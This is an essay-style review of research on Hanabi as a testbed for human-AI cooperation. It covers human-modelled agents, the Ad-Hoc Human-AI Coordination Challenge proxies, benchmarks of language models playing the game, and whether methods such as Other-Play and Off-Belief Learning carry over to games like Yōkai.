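An agent can learn something useful from much less data if its designer decides in advance what it should consider. Kantack used this approach for Cyclone, which won the 2021 contest at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (*Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, 2021).

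Cyclone scores each possible move on 12 factors, such as the chance that a played card fits or that a hint singles out a playable card. It multiplies each factor by a weight, adds up the results and makes the move with the highest total. Kantack first adjusted the weights to match 376 of his own decisions. The resulting model of his play agreed with 64% of them. Hu and colleagues' clone matched about the same share of human moves, but it was tested on new games by many different people. Kantack then searched for new weights that helped Cyclone score well with the model of him as its partner.

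The new weights differ from the human-like ones in sensible ways. Getting the partner to play a useful card counts more than six times as much. The agent incurs a penalty of 5 for singling out a card that can't be played, while the human-like version had no such penalty. It also gives less weight to playing a card that its partner has singled out. The agent follows the convention strictly when it gives hints, but allows for human partners who follow it less strictly.

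In the contest, 21 people each played two games with each of seven agents, but the published comparison covers only four of the agents. Cyclone averaged 16.5 points, about four more than an agent trained with Off-Belief Learning. Kantack calls this a record for play with people, but the earlier scores came from other groups, and he doesn't say whether a lost game counted as zero. The comparison with the Off-Belief agent is more useful because the same people played with both agents. It suggests that a crude model of human decisions can work better than a sophisticated method that uses no human data, at least with these players.

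### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Experiments with people are expensive, and nobody can repeat them exactly. For the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge of 2025, Dizdarević and colleagues therefore built human proxies, which are trained agents that stand in for human players in tests. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live and released 1,858 of the two-player games and 1,221 of the three-player games. They kept the rest private, partly to encourage methods that need little human data.

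There are four proxies, two for each team size. Each started as a clone of the full collection and then played 5 billion turns of self-play. Its training minimised

$$L = (1-w)\,L_{\text{RL}} + w\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{clone}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{proxy}}),$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement learning objective and falls as the agent learns to score more points. The second term grows when the proxy neglects moves that the clone would often make. The weight $w$ was 0.2 or 0.3 for two players and 0.1 or 0.15 for three. When Dizdarević and colleagues removed the second term, the agent soon forgot how to play well even with its own copy.

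Developers never receive the proxies. They register an experiment in advance and connect their agent to a server, where it plays 1,000 games under strict scoring. They get only one attempt, so they can't keep adjusting an agent until it suits these partners. An optional second part tests how well the agent predicts human moves in unpublished games.

### How human the proxies are

Dizdarević and colleagues checked the two-player proxies in several ways.

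- **Skill.** The proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 points with their own copies, close to the human average. They lost at most 0.1% of games, compared with 11% and 18% for the clones they started from.
- **Predicting moves.** Their first choice matched the human move 63% of the time, slightly less than the 67% that the clones managed. The human move was among their top four choices 95% of the time.
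- **Habits.** People gave a hint on 47% of the turns when they had a token, and the proxies on 45% and 48%. The proxies also knew about as much as people did about the cards they played.
- **Compatibility.** The proxies played well with each other and with the original clones.

The researchers also went through a sample game move by move and found that seven of the first 56 moves broke the H-Group's conventions. One proxy received a hint to play its blue 3 but did not play it for three turns in a row. The researchers consider most of the errors to be ones a person might make, such as confusing one convention with another.

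These checks make it likely that the proxies play much like the average hanab.live player in common situations. They are less informative about rare situations, because an agent could match people's overall habits and still not follow a convention that comes up once every few games.

In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) looked for such losses by training their own clone on 1,700 of the released games. They measured its convention gap, which is how much less often its plays failed than expected from the literal content of hints. The clone's gap was +59.9 points when it played its newest card straight after a colour hint touched that card, a common situation, so it had learned to treat such hints as a signal to play. When a colour hint touched a different card, as in a finesse, the gap was +61.3 points for people and −5.7 for the clone.

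But the clone lost every game it played with a copy of itself, so Fukushima and Puphal had to pair it with a level-5 Off-Belief agent. Such agents rarely play a card in response to a hint about a different card, and there is no reason to think they intend their own hints to be read that way. A person who knew the finesse would probably have misplayed with this partner too. The experiment therefore can't show whether the clone failed to learn the finesse or applied it to hints that weren't meant as finesses.

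The challenge's proxies learned from nearly 60 times as many two-player games and then improved through self-play, so they may have kept more of the rare conventions. The same method could measure this directly by testing the proxies with each other.

### The leaderboard

The next table gives the two-player launch results, except those of a language model. "Released" means that the agent learned only from the published games.

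| Agent | Human games used | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to a clone | Released | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 19 |
| Clone improved like the proxies | Released | 12.76 | 15 |
| Ordinary self-play (IPPO) | None | 10.16 | 14 |
| Clone | Released | 2.12 | 0 |
| Best response to a clone | All | 22.59 | 23 |
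| Proxies with their own copies | All | 22.76 | 23 |

Fictitious Co-Play trains one agent with many self-play agents, including earlier, weaker versions of them. The challenge's announcement, AH2AC2, lists the same scores. The organisers add new entries to the challenge's website, so other methods may have scored higher since.

Off-Belief Learning ranked first among the agents that kept to the data limit, although it used no human games. The clone of the released games lost more than half its games, but a best response to such a clone averaged 19.41. An agent can evidently learn a good deal about playing with people by training with even a poor model of them. Other-Play's median score is five points above its average, so it coordinated well in many games and lost others completely.

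The best-response agent that used all the data came within 0.2 points of the proxies' own scores. More data clearly helps, but the proxies and this agent's training partner were cloned from the same games, so the test was close to its training. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how it would do with people.

In three-player games, the method used to make the proxies scored 14.03 points, compared with 11.89 for a best response, when both used only the released games. The researchers had no three-player Off-Belief agent to test.

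### Whom the proxies stand for

All the games in the collection follow the H-Group's conventions, so an agent that does well with the proxies might do badly with people who play differently. Dizdarević and colleagues reply that the data contain "a variety of playstyles", because players mix different parts of the system.

The players vary, but within a shared system of conventions. Fukushima and Puphal found that hanab.live players who were nearly strangers had a convention gap of +22.1 points, not far below the +26.6 of pairs with at least five recorded games together, apparently because they could rely on conventions both had learned elsewhere. Fukushima and colleagues caution that their sample from the site does not represent casual play. The challenge's collection also apparently leaves out lost games, so the proxies have learned mostly from games that went reasonably well.

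The proxies add little variety. The two for each team size work well together, so an agent that plays well with one will probably play well with the other. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that the proxies take the whole history of a game into account, so they can respond to a partner with different conventions. But the proxies learned from the games of a single human community, and in self-play they played only with copies of themselves. The low scores of several agents on the leaderboard suggest that the proxies don't adapt very well.

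Results with other groups also suggest that the ranking could change, and they show that a high score with the proxies does not guarantee a high score with other partners. Hu and colleagues report that methods without human data, including Off-Belief Learning, scored around 16 points with a clone of Board Game Arena players, while piKL3 and the plain best response scored around 23 with the models they were trained with. At Johns Hopkins, an Off-Belief agent averaged about 12.5 points with people, whereas level 4 of Off-Belief Learning averaged 21.04 with the proxies. Differences in skill could explain part of this, since the proxies hardly ever lose a game with their own copies and the Board Game Arena clone was much weaker.

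The proxies are most useful for comparing agents meant to play with hanab.live regulars, but they need checking even for that use. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the real test is to have people play with the proxies, which they leave to future work. Having people play with the agents on the leaderboard would be just as useful. If those agents ranked in the same order with hanab.live regulars as with the proxies, developers could trust the proxies for that community. Repeating the test with casual players from Board Game Arena would show whether the ranking holds outside it.

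## Language models as players

Most of the agents described so far either followed hand-written rules or learned Hanabi from huge numbers of games. A general language model can play without such preparation once someone describes the position in words, because its training text probably included the rules and players' advice. It can also give a reason for every move.

Earlier language models needed training on the game. *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) reports that versions of BERT, a small model from 2018, averaged about 10 points after training on Hanabi, and that larger versions did no better. A version of GPT-2 averaged about 4.5, and LLaMA-7B also played poorly.

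### What the model receives each turn

For *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues tested 17 general models without any such training. They used three set-ups, named after characters in the Sherlock Holmes stories:

- **Watson** describes the stacks, tokens, lives, discards and partners' hands, and what hints have directly told each player. It suggests a few priorities, such as playing safe cards first, but does not explain the rules.
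- **Sherlock** adds the rules, strategic advice and a list of the colours and ranks each card could still have, given past hints. It tells the model to calculate probabilities before it chooses.
- **Mycroft** takes away the ready-made deductions. The model sees the moves since its last turn, the previous position and its own previous answer. It has to keep a written record of what every player knows.

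In each set-up, the model rates every legal move from −1 to 1, gives a reason and picks a move.

Watson and Sherlock present each turn as a new problem and leave out who gave each hint and when, so they mainly test how well a model uses the literal content of hints. Most conventions depend on the sequence of moves, which only Mycroft shows.

### Scores by model and set-up

Each model played ten games at each team size with copies of itself, using the same shuffles as the other models. The researchers used partial scoring. The table shows average scores across all team sizes, rounded to whole points. The first four models listed are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

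| Model | Watson | Sherlock | Mycroft |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| Grok-3-mini | 14 | 17 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| o4-mini | 15 | 15 | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11 | 8 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9 | 5 | – |

All these models came out in the first half of 2025. *Are LLMs Generalist Hanabi Agents?*, an early workshop version of the study, covered 13 models and described the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models as "clear, though narrowing". Each average comes from only 40 games, so differences of a point or so between models could be due to chance.

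The extra help in Sherlock raised the scores of most reasoning models but lowered those of every non-reasoning model except Mistral Medium 3. The answer format may partly explain the lower scores. In Watson, models write their reasoning before rating the moves. Sherlock reverses this order, so a non-reasoning model has to rate every move before it has worked anything out. Ramesh and colleagues think that putting the reasoning first would probably restore these models' Watson scores.

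The best models' 17 points are about what the hand-written program Piers scores in two-player games with a copy of itself, even under strict scoring. Specialised agents do much better. SPARTA averages 24.61 points with two players. R3D2, the text-based agent that Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues trained on Hanabi, scores at least 20 with two to four players and about 18 with five. Ramesh and colleagues also collected 80,699 human results from the website BoardGameGeek, and the best models scored about as well as the lowest quarter of these.

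Small differences in how researchers run the test can matter more than the choice of model. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 points in two-player games with the Watson prompt, but an earlier benchmark, SPIN-Bench, reported only 6 for the same model.

### Losing track of the cards

Models scored lower in the Mycroft setting, where they had to keep their own records, than in the Sherlock setting. The drop was about one point for o3, two for Grok-3-mini and nearly four for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini.

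One of o4-mini's five-player games shows how this happens. Hints had marked one of its cards as yellow and as a 2, which meant that its other three cards were neither. The model recorded this correctly and played the yellow 2. On its next turn, it wrote that all three of the other cards could be 2s and that one could be yellow. It had dropped what it wrote one turn earlier, although nothing had happened since then to change it.

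Ramesh and colleagues had o4-mini compare such records with the correct ones and rate them from 0 to 1. o4-mini's own records averaged 0.25 and Grok-3-mini's averaged 0.46. These ratings are only a rough guide to the errors, which a program could have counted exactly, but they are consistent with the drops in score.

Weaker models also made more basic mistakes. One planned to play a green 5 on a stack that had reached 2, for an expected gain of three points. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model in the study, had a partner who held two playable 1s. It rejected a hint about the 1s as redundant because the partner already knew about them "from their own hand", although players can't see their own cards. It pointed out two useless 3s instead.

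Prompting a model to reason more about its partners did not reliably help. Ramesh and colleagues split each decision among several copies of a model, one of which inferred teammates' intentions from their past moves. In two-player games, these inferences made the scores so erratic that the researchers removed that copy. One game reached 23 points, while a few ended below 10.

### Different models in one team

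To see how models play with unfamiliar partners, the researchers put one Grok-3-mini in teams otherwise made up of o4-mini. In Mycroft, all-o4-mini teams averaged 11.3 points and all-Grok-3-mini teams averaged 14.9. The mixed teams averaged roughly 13, about 1.7 points more than the all-o4-mini teams. If the score rose in proportion to Grok-3-mini's share of the seats, the mixed teams would have averaged about 12.5.

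This is very different from self-play agents, whose performance collapses with unfamiliar partners. Ramesh and colleagues interpret it as evidence that language models are robust to different partners. But simple rule-based agents also play well with different partners, because they rely on the literal content of hints. The two language models also had the same strategic advice in their prompts. They may have played well together because neither used a private code, rather than because either adapted to the other. The experiment covered only one pair of models, and a partner with unfamiliar conventions would be a harder test.

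### Explaining the purpose of a hint

*LLM-Hanabi* tries to measure directly whether models understand each other's hints. It covers 14 models from 2024 and 2025, each of which played 30 to 50 five-player games with copies of itself. Suppose Alice gives Carla a hint. The benchmark collects three short statements:

1. Alice explains why she gave the hint.
2. Alice predicts how Carla will interpret it.
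3. Carla says what she thinks Alice meant.

Another language model then compares these statements. The first-order score measures how well Carla's interpretation matches Alice's explanation. The second-order score measures how well Alice's prediction matches Carla's interpretation.

Models were better at first-order inference than second-order inference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 87 out of 100 on the first and 68 on the second, and GPT-4.1 scored 84 and 72. First-order scores also correlated more strongly with game scores (0.76, compared with 0.58). The study concludes that interpreting a partner's reasons matters more for cooperation than predicting how the partner will interpret a hint.

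The data do not establish this. Both correlations rest on 14 models, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12, recalculated from the published averages). More capable models are also likely to be better at both explaining hints and playing cards, even if neither ability helps the other.

The models played poorly. The study reports scores on a 100-point scale, where four points apparently equal one point in Hanabi, since every minimum and maximum is a multiple of four. DeepSeek-R1's leading score of 30 would then be 7.5 points, about half of what it scored with five players in Ramesh and colleagues' tests. No model's games averaged more than 26 turns, but a five-player game needs at least 35 to run through the deck. Many games must have ended early, so the results are little evidence of how the models play in the later stages, when players have more past hints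 to interpret.

The first-order score may also overstate theory of mind, because Alice and Carla are copies of one model. If that model tends to explain any hint with "this card is playable", their statements will match whether or not Carla has thought about Alice's reasons.

### Whether the stated reason explains the move

*LLM-Hanabi* also assumes in its scoring that Alice's explanation is her real reason for giving the hint. Researchers can partly check this assumption, because the full position is on record and may show that an explanation is false.

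On the turn when o4-mini lost track of its cards, it discarded a card and explained that no hint would give a teammate a safe play. The team had two hint tokens, and either of two hints would have given one. One teammate knew that a card was blue, and a hint about 2s would have identified it as the blue 2, which was playable because the blue stack was at 1. Another teammate knew that a card was white, and a hint about 1s would have identified it as the white 1, which was also playable. The model's answer doesn't show whether it overlooked both hints or chose the discard for some other reason and then justified it.

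A model can also give a false reason for a good move. Ramesh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to imitate answers by o3 and Grok-3-mini. In the same opening position as before, it now correctly told its partner about the 1s. But it explained that the hint would point to exactly one card, the yellow 1, although the partner also held the white 1.

The order of the answer provides stronger evidence. A language model writes one word at a time, and in Sherlock the reason comes after the ratings, so a non-reasoning model's written reason can't have produced its ratings. One such model rated playing its yellow 5 at 0.9 when the yellow stack was at 2. It then wrote that the next card should be a 3 but that playing a higher one "might be safe" in some situations, which looks like a justification for the rating it had already given.

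Reasoning models work through a problem before they write the answer, so their stated reasons could accurately summarize that work. Still, some models chose a move after rating another higher, though reasoning models did this less often.

A tester could check a model's explanation by changing the facts it relies on. If the model explains a hint by citing Carla's playable blue 2, the tester could replace that card with a blue 4, which isn't playable, and ask for a move again. If the model gives the same hint with a new explanation, its first explanation probably wasn't the real reason for the hint.

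### DeepSeek-R1 with the human proxies

For their 2025 challenge, Dizdarević and colleagues also paired DeepSeek-R1, released that January, with their human proxies, the agents trained on games from hanab.live. They tried one prompt that described only the current position and another that also explained the H-Group's conventions. Each result comes from 100 games under strict scoring.

| Prompt | Two players: average | Median | Three players: average | Median |
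|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 | 18 |
| With H-Group conventions | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 | 18 |

A median of zero means that at least half the two-player games ended with all three lives lost. With the conventions, the games the team finished must therefore have averaged nearly 20 points or more. DeepSeek-R1 could play well with these partners but often misplayed too many cards. Level 4 of Off-Belief Learning, which used no human games either, averaged 21.04.

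The conventions nearly doubled the score in two-player games, an increase too large to be due to chance, but made no clear difference in three-player games. DeepSeek-R1 matched the best of the other agents in the three-player games, though that comparison did not include Off-Belief Learning.

These partners were stand-ins for people. Neither Dizdarević and colleagues nor the two benchmarks above tested language models with human players, so there is no equivalent of the experiments in which people played with Other-Play or piKL3.

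### Memorised advice and newer models

A language model that makes a sensible move may have worked it out or may be repeating advice from a guide. The H-Group's documents and many forum discussions about the game are public. Ramesh and colleagues point out that models do reasonably well with different team sizes and very little context, so they can't simply be recalling solutions to particular positions. But they could still be recalling general advice, such as "Tell your partner about 1s at the start," which works with any number of players.

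DeepSeek-R1's results suggest that describing a convention in a model's training text is not enough to make the model use it. If the training text included the H-Group's guide, DeepSeek-R1 made little use of it until the prompt explained the conventions again. To separate recall from reasoning, researchers could write a new set of conventions, build partners that follow it and explain it in the prompt. If this explanation helped DeepSeek-R1 as much as the explanation of the H-Group's conventions did, the model would have to be applying it, because the new conventions could not have been in its training text.

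All the full-game scores above come from models released by mid-2025, so they are no guide to what current models can do. The later evidence is indirect. In Beaumaster and Schrater's 2026 test of how well models read Hanabi partners, Claude Opus 5.5 made far fewer mistakes than GPT-5.4-mini. Epoch AI tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on a different card game, Earthborne Rangers. All three scored far below an expert's 20 out of 21 and did not improve over 30 attempts, even though they could take notes. But that game has much longer rules than Hanabi, and the result is weak evidence of how well these models would interpret a partner's hints. Ramesh and colleagues have published their prompts, code and shuffles, so repeating their test with current models would be easy.

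## Whether the findings carry over to other tasks

Research on Hanabi could be useful for other tasks in four ways, each of which needs its own evidence. An agent trained on the game might do better at a different task, or its training method might work there even if the agent has to be retrained from scratch. A way of measuring cooperation might also carry over, and so might a general finding about people and machines.

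Most Hanabi agents can't attempt another task. SAD's network, for example, takes only a description of Hanabi cards as input and outputs only a Hanabi move. A language model can read a description of a new task, so researchers can test whether training it on Hanabi improves its performance on other tasks.

### A language model trained on Hanabi

For *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on about 6,000 examples from o3's games. The training rewarded Qwen for choosing moves that another language model had rated highly. This raised its average Hanabi score with the Sherlock prompt from about 4.8 to 12.3 points. The researchers then compared the trained model with the original on four other tests.

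| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Group guessing game, first 200 games | 61.0% | 73.0% |
| Group guessing game, second 200 games | 60.5% | 71.5% |
| Reasoning about time, shortest texts | 84.0% | 85.6% |
| Reasoning about time, medium texts | 62.6% | 66.8% |
| Reasoning about time, longest texts | 37.2% | 43.6% |
| Following instructions | 30.9% | 31.5% |
| Competition mathematics | 48.7% | 50.0% |

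The change in the model's ability to follow instructions is within the margin of error. In mathematics, the share of problems the model solved at least once in ten attempts stayed at 73.3%. The improvement in reasoning about time was larger for longer texts. Ramesh and colleagues attribute it to training on Mycroft games, in which a player must track a changing position. This is plausible, but a search program picked out relevant passages for the model, so the test did not require it to track a whole text.

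### What the guessing game measures

Of these tests, only the guessing game involves cooperation. With 400 games for each model, an improvement of 11 to 12 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less clear that the model learned to cooperate.

In this game, ten copies of a model each propose a whole number, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target within 50 rounds. The copies don't see each other's numbers or know how many players there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

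Copies that always make the same choice can get stuck. Suppose ten copies must propose numbers that add up to 503. If they all propose 50, the total is 500, and if they all switch to 51, it is 510. To reach 503, exactly three of them have to switch. They might manage this by considering what the others will do, but they could also succeed by luck. If each copy has an independent 30% chance of switching, exactly three will switch 27% of the time.

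Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, found that randomness does help. In 7,150 games between copies of GPT-4.1, raising the temperature (a setting that makes a model's answers more varied) from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50%. That increase would raise a 61% success rate to 70%, a gain close to that from Qwen's Hanabi training. Riedl also found little coordination between agents given only the plain instructions, the version Ramesh and colleagues used. Agents took on stable, complementary roles when Riedl gave them personalities and told them to think about what the others might do.

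The trained Qwen model may therefore win more often because its proposals vary more, because it uses the feedback better, or because it allows for the other players. Ramesh and colleagues compared it only with the untrained model, so their results can't separate these explanations. Riedl's statistical tests could help by shuffling the game records to break the links between agents, then measuring how much of the apparent coordination remains. Another way would be to give the same model an equal amount of training on a single-player game. If that improved its guessing just as much, the benefit would not be specific to cooperation.

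### Training on other games

Games without cooperation can also improve a model's general reasoning. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models through self-play on noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker and a simple negotiation game. This improved results by up to 10% across eight reasoning tests.

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained separate copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on noughts and crosses, tiny poker and Mini Hanabi, where the maximum score is four. The original model averaged 60.7% on seven tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Training on Mini Hanabi raised this to 62.1%, while training on noughts and crosses raised it to 63.5%. The model trained on noughts and crosses also got better at Mini Hanabi, although noughts and crosses has no partners or hidden information. Yuan and colleagues suggest that it had learned broadly useful skills such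 as planning over several turns.

The researchers then used the models in two systems where several copies work on a question together. The models trained on competitive games did particularly well in a system based on debate, and the one trained on Mini Hanabi did particularly well in a cooperative system. This is better evidence that something specific to cooperation carried over, because it compares different training games. But the differences were small, and some of the tests had few questions. One of the mathematics tests has only 30, so two more correct answers raise the score by almost seven percentage points.

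### Staying close to human play

Some training methods have a stronger record outside Hanabi than the agents trained with them. piKL3 is based on search with a penalty for moves that humans are unlikely to make. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* tested this kind of search in chess, Go and Diplomacy, a board game in which players form and break alliances.

Diplomacy players all move at once, and the study used a version without negotiation. The program simulates the coming round many times. After each simulation, it calculates how much better or worse each possible move would have done and makes the better moves more likely next time. A penalty keeps its choices close to those of a model that imitates people. The program predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation model and played substantially better. In Go, search raised the accuracy of predicting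 professional players' moves from 57.8% to 58.5%. In both chess and Go, some settings made the program better at predicting human moves and let it beat the plain imitation model in more than 90% of games.

The method has also been used in driving. Dizdarević and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cornelisse and Vinitsky that produced human-compatible driving policies by combining self-play with a penalty for departing from human driving data. The Hanabi proxies build partly on that study, so here an idea from driving carried over to Hanabi.

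The results in chess, Go and Diplomacy are good evidence that the method is useful in very different tasks. They don't show that success in Hanabi predicts success elsewhere, because researchers developed the method for several games at once and reported the Hanabi results in an appendix. The tests in the other three games measured how well programs predicted people's moves and how often they beat other programs, but not how well people could work with the program as a partner.

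### Training with many partners

Fictitious co-play trains one agent with many others. Siu and colleagues describe it as effective with people in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Dizdarević and colleagues trained such an agent for Hanabi with 144 partners, four from each of 36 training runs, but it averaged only 14.0 points with the two-player human proxies. They conclude that this kind of training may not be enough in complex games with hidden information.

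The difference is probably in how easily a player can see what a partner is doing. If a cook carries an onion towards a pot, the purpose is fairly obvious even to a stranger. A yellow hint in Hanabi could mean almost anything, and 36 training runs may produce 36 codes that are all unlike human conventions. But the Hanabi result comes from a single training run and was measured with proxies, while the Overcooked result comes from play with people. The low ratings that people gave the related Any-Play agent in Siu and colleagues' 2025 experiment are some further evidence.

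### The same methods in another card game

The most direct test of Hanabi methods in another cooperative game uses Yōkai, a card game about sorting hidden cards. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and Bulling, 2025) introduced a software version. The 2026 edition (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues) compares three methods that had almost closed the gap between self-play and cross-play in Hanabi: Other-Play, Off-Belief Learning and high-entropy training. High-entropy training is ordinary self-play with an unusually large reward for varied moves. In two-player Hanabi, its agents average 24.48 points with their own copies and 24.47 with agents from other training runs.

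The simplest version of Yōkai has nine face-down cards, three in each of three colours, and the players must move them until each colour forms a connected group. On each turn, a player secretly looks at two cards, moves one, and then either turns over a hint card or places one on a face-down card. Hint cards can show several colours, and players may place them on cards of a different colour. Players can end the game early for a higher score, but they lose if the colours are not yet grouped. With two players, a team that uses every hint correctly scores only 4 points. The theoretical maximum is 20, which a team can get only if the cards happen to start in the right places and the players end the game immediately.

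The table shows average two-player scores. The software reminded the agents of every card they had seen, so these results do not depend on memory.

| Method | Own copy | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| High-entropy training | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 |

With unfamiliar partners, all three specialised methods did better than ordinary self-play, so part of their benefit carried over. But they lost much more in cross-play than they do in Hanabi. Five people who played 25 games without the memory aid averaged 5.7 points, though this sample is too small for a firm comparison.

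Ruhdorfer and colleagues point out that the ranking also changed. In Hanabi, high-entropy training does best in cross-play, followed by Off-Belief Learning and then Other-Play. In Yōkai, Other-Play came first and Off-Belief Learning last. Other-Play's lead over high-entropy training could be due to chance, since the latter's score has a standard error of 0.8 points. The reversal between Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning is much clearer.

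Off-Belief Learning may have lost an important advantage in Yōkai. Its level-1 agents treat earlier moves as random, but they can still learn from a random hint in Hanabi because hints there are always true. In Yōkai, a randomly placed hint card gives no information about the card underneath, so level-1 agents have much less to learn from. The method also scored poorly when paired with copies of itself, so mismatched conventions do not fully explain its low cross-play score.

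Other-Play also had to be adapted for Yōkai. In Hanabi, relabelling the colours during training is usually enough. When Ruhdorfer and colleagues did only this in Yōkai, agents averaged 7.6 points with copies of themselves but 2.1 with other agents, apparently because they still relied on particular areas of the table. Also rotating the table at random raised the cross-play score to 4.8.

With more players, the agents often failed to learn the game at all. The three-player high-entropy agents ended every game immediately. Results from these larger games therefore provide little evidence about coordination.

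Removing arbitrary conventions may also leave agents with no way to choose. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) show this with a game in which two players must pick the same one of five cards. As with the ten identical levers, Other-Play agents can only match by chance. The researchers let each agent see which objects its partner was paying attention to, and trained it to direct its own attention accordingly. These agents had the best cross-play scores in the card game, a food-gathering game and a version of Overcooked where only one cook sees the recipe. However, they had extra information of a kind that Hanabi's rules deliberately exclude.

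### Which measures and findings might travel

None of the measures Siu and colleagues tested strongly predicted how people rated their AI teammates in Hanabi, where players can do little except play cards and give hints. They therefore doubt that anyone will find a general formula for what people want in an AI teammate, especially in settings where many more things can affect people's opinions.

This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Most of the measures give each agent a single value, so they can't explain why two people rate the same agent differently. If differences between agents account for a quarter of the variation in ratings, even a perfect measure of those differences would correlate with individual ratings at only $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$. Hanabi may also leave out good predictors of preferences, such as how clearly a teammate explains a decision.

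Siu and colleagues expect some measures to carry over better than others. In Hanabi, people gave higher ratings to agents with more varied moves, but on a production line they might want a teammate that does the same thing every time. Team performance and dominated moves should matter more widely, because almost any task has better and worse results, and choices that are worse than an alternative whatever happens. People can still mistake a good move for a bad one, as spectators first did with AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Siu and colleagues therefore suggest that agents avoid moves that only look dominated, or explain them beforehand. They have not yet tested these predictions in another task.

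Fukushima and colleagues make a more limited claim for the convention gap. They say researchers can use the same method for other tasks if they can estimate how often someone relying only on literal content would fail, but can't expect that estimate to be exact.

For example, suppose someone asks a robot for "the cup" when there are three on the table. If all three are equally likely, a robot that used only the literal request would fail two times in three. If the robot being tested failed 20% of the time, the gap would be about +47 percentage points. But if people nearly always want the nearest cup, a robot could do well by always choosing that one, without learning anything from how the person asked. In Hanabi, the shuffled deck determines the odds, but here the researcher has to estimate them, and any error in the estimate would make the measured gap wrong. Fukushima and colleagues suggest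 using Hanabi to check approximate versions of the measure against exact ones.

Success in self-play does not guarantee success with other partners, and this finding has the broadest support across tasks. In Yōkai, ordinary self-play agents lost almost four-fifths of their score when they played with agents from other training runs. Fukushima and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Carroll and others, in which self-play agents failed with people in Overcooked. These games differ from Hanabi in their rules, their actions and what players can see, so the problem is not peculiar to Hanabi.

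### What the game leaves out

Critics and defenders of Hanabi mostly agree on how it differs from everyday cooperation but disagree on how much the differences matter. Siu and colleagues call the game an extreme example of teamwork but also an ideal laboratory, because its restrictions remove many other influences on how people and programs work together. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* applies a similar principle to a different game, designed to be as easy as possible in every respect except theory of mind. It also criticises existing tests for their narrow scope.

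Everyone in Hanabi knows the rules, but two people who start a job together may have different ideas of what it involves. In *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024) object that research on zero-shot coordination usually assumes that all the agents know the exact problem, know that the others know it, and so on. They extend the existing approach by treating the true rules as a hidden part of the situation, like an unseen card, and training agents on many versions of a problem that the agents observe imperfectly. These agents coordinated well with new partners even without exact shared knowledge of the problem.

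Hanabi players also share a single goal, and *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) lists the game under situations of pure common interest. Hanabi therefore can't test whether an agent bargains fairly or notices that a partner is acting selfishly. The advantage is that players' interests never conflict, so a failure must come from poor play, bad luck or a misunderstanding. The results in Diplomacy suggest that at least one method also works when players have competing goals.

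In Hanabi, players take turns and can see exactly what each person did. Drivers on a road or cooks in a kitchen act at the same time as one another, and hesitating is also a choice with consequences. A defender of Hanabi can reply that separate turns make it possible to study each decision. Fukushima and colleagues' exact calculation, for example, needs a complete record of what a player knew before each play. But an agent that needs several minutes to choose a good hint would be too slow for a busy junction, even if it understood its partner well.

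Mistakes in Hanabi do no harm outside the game, where the worst result is a score of zero. Ramesh and colleagues see this as a strength, because researchers can develop cooperative agents without putting anyone at risk. Dizdarević and colleagues warn that rigid conventions could be dangerous in settings where people can't adapt to them. Strict scoring, which gives a team zero if it loses all its lives, does give players some reason to be careful. If a team has 20 points and one life left, and could gain only one more point, it should play a card only if the chance of success is above 20/21, or about 95%. The team can make this calculation because the rules fix how many points a mistake can lose, whereas an agent in a hospital would first have to work out how bad each mistake could be.

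The ban on conversation is harder to defend as a model of ordinary teamwork. If Alice could say "play your newest card, it's the blue 1", Carla would have nothing left to infer. The ban therefore makes the game a good test of implied meaning, which people also rely on when they talk. But the game doesn't test how partners agree on a plan, explain a strange decision or repair a misunderstanding.

Hanabi players can't ask each other what a hint meant. Outside the game, a short question often prevents a serious mistake, so an agent that is only average at reading hints but knows when to ask could be a better partner than one that reads them well and never asks. The cooperative game Yōkai tests a related ability, because players must judge whether they know enough to end the game. When Other-Play agents ended a game early, they won 93% of the time with their own copies but 83% with agents from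 other training runs, so they judged this less well with unfamiliar partners.

Researchers could test an agent's ability to ask questions by making a small change to Hanabi's rules. A player could spend a hint token to ask whether the last hint meant "play this card", and the partner would have to answer yes or no. A good agent should ask more often with a stranger than with a copy of itself, and more often when the team has one life left than when it has three.
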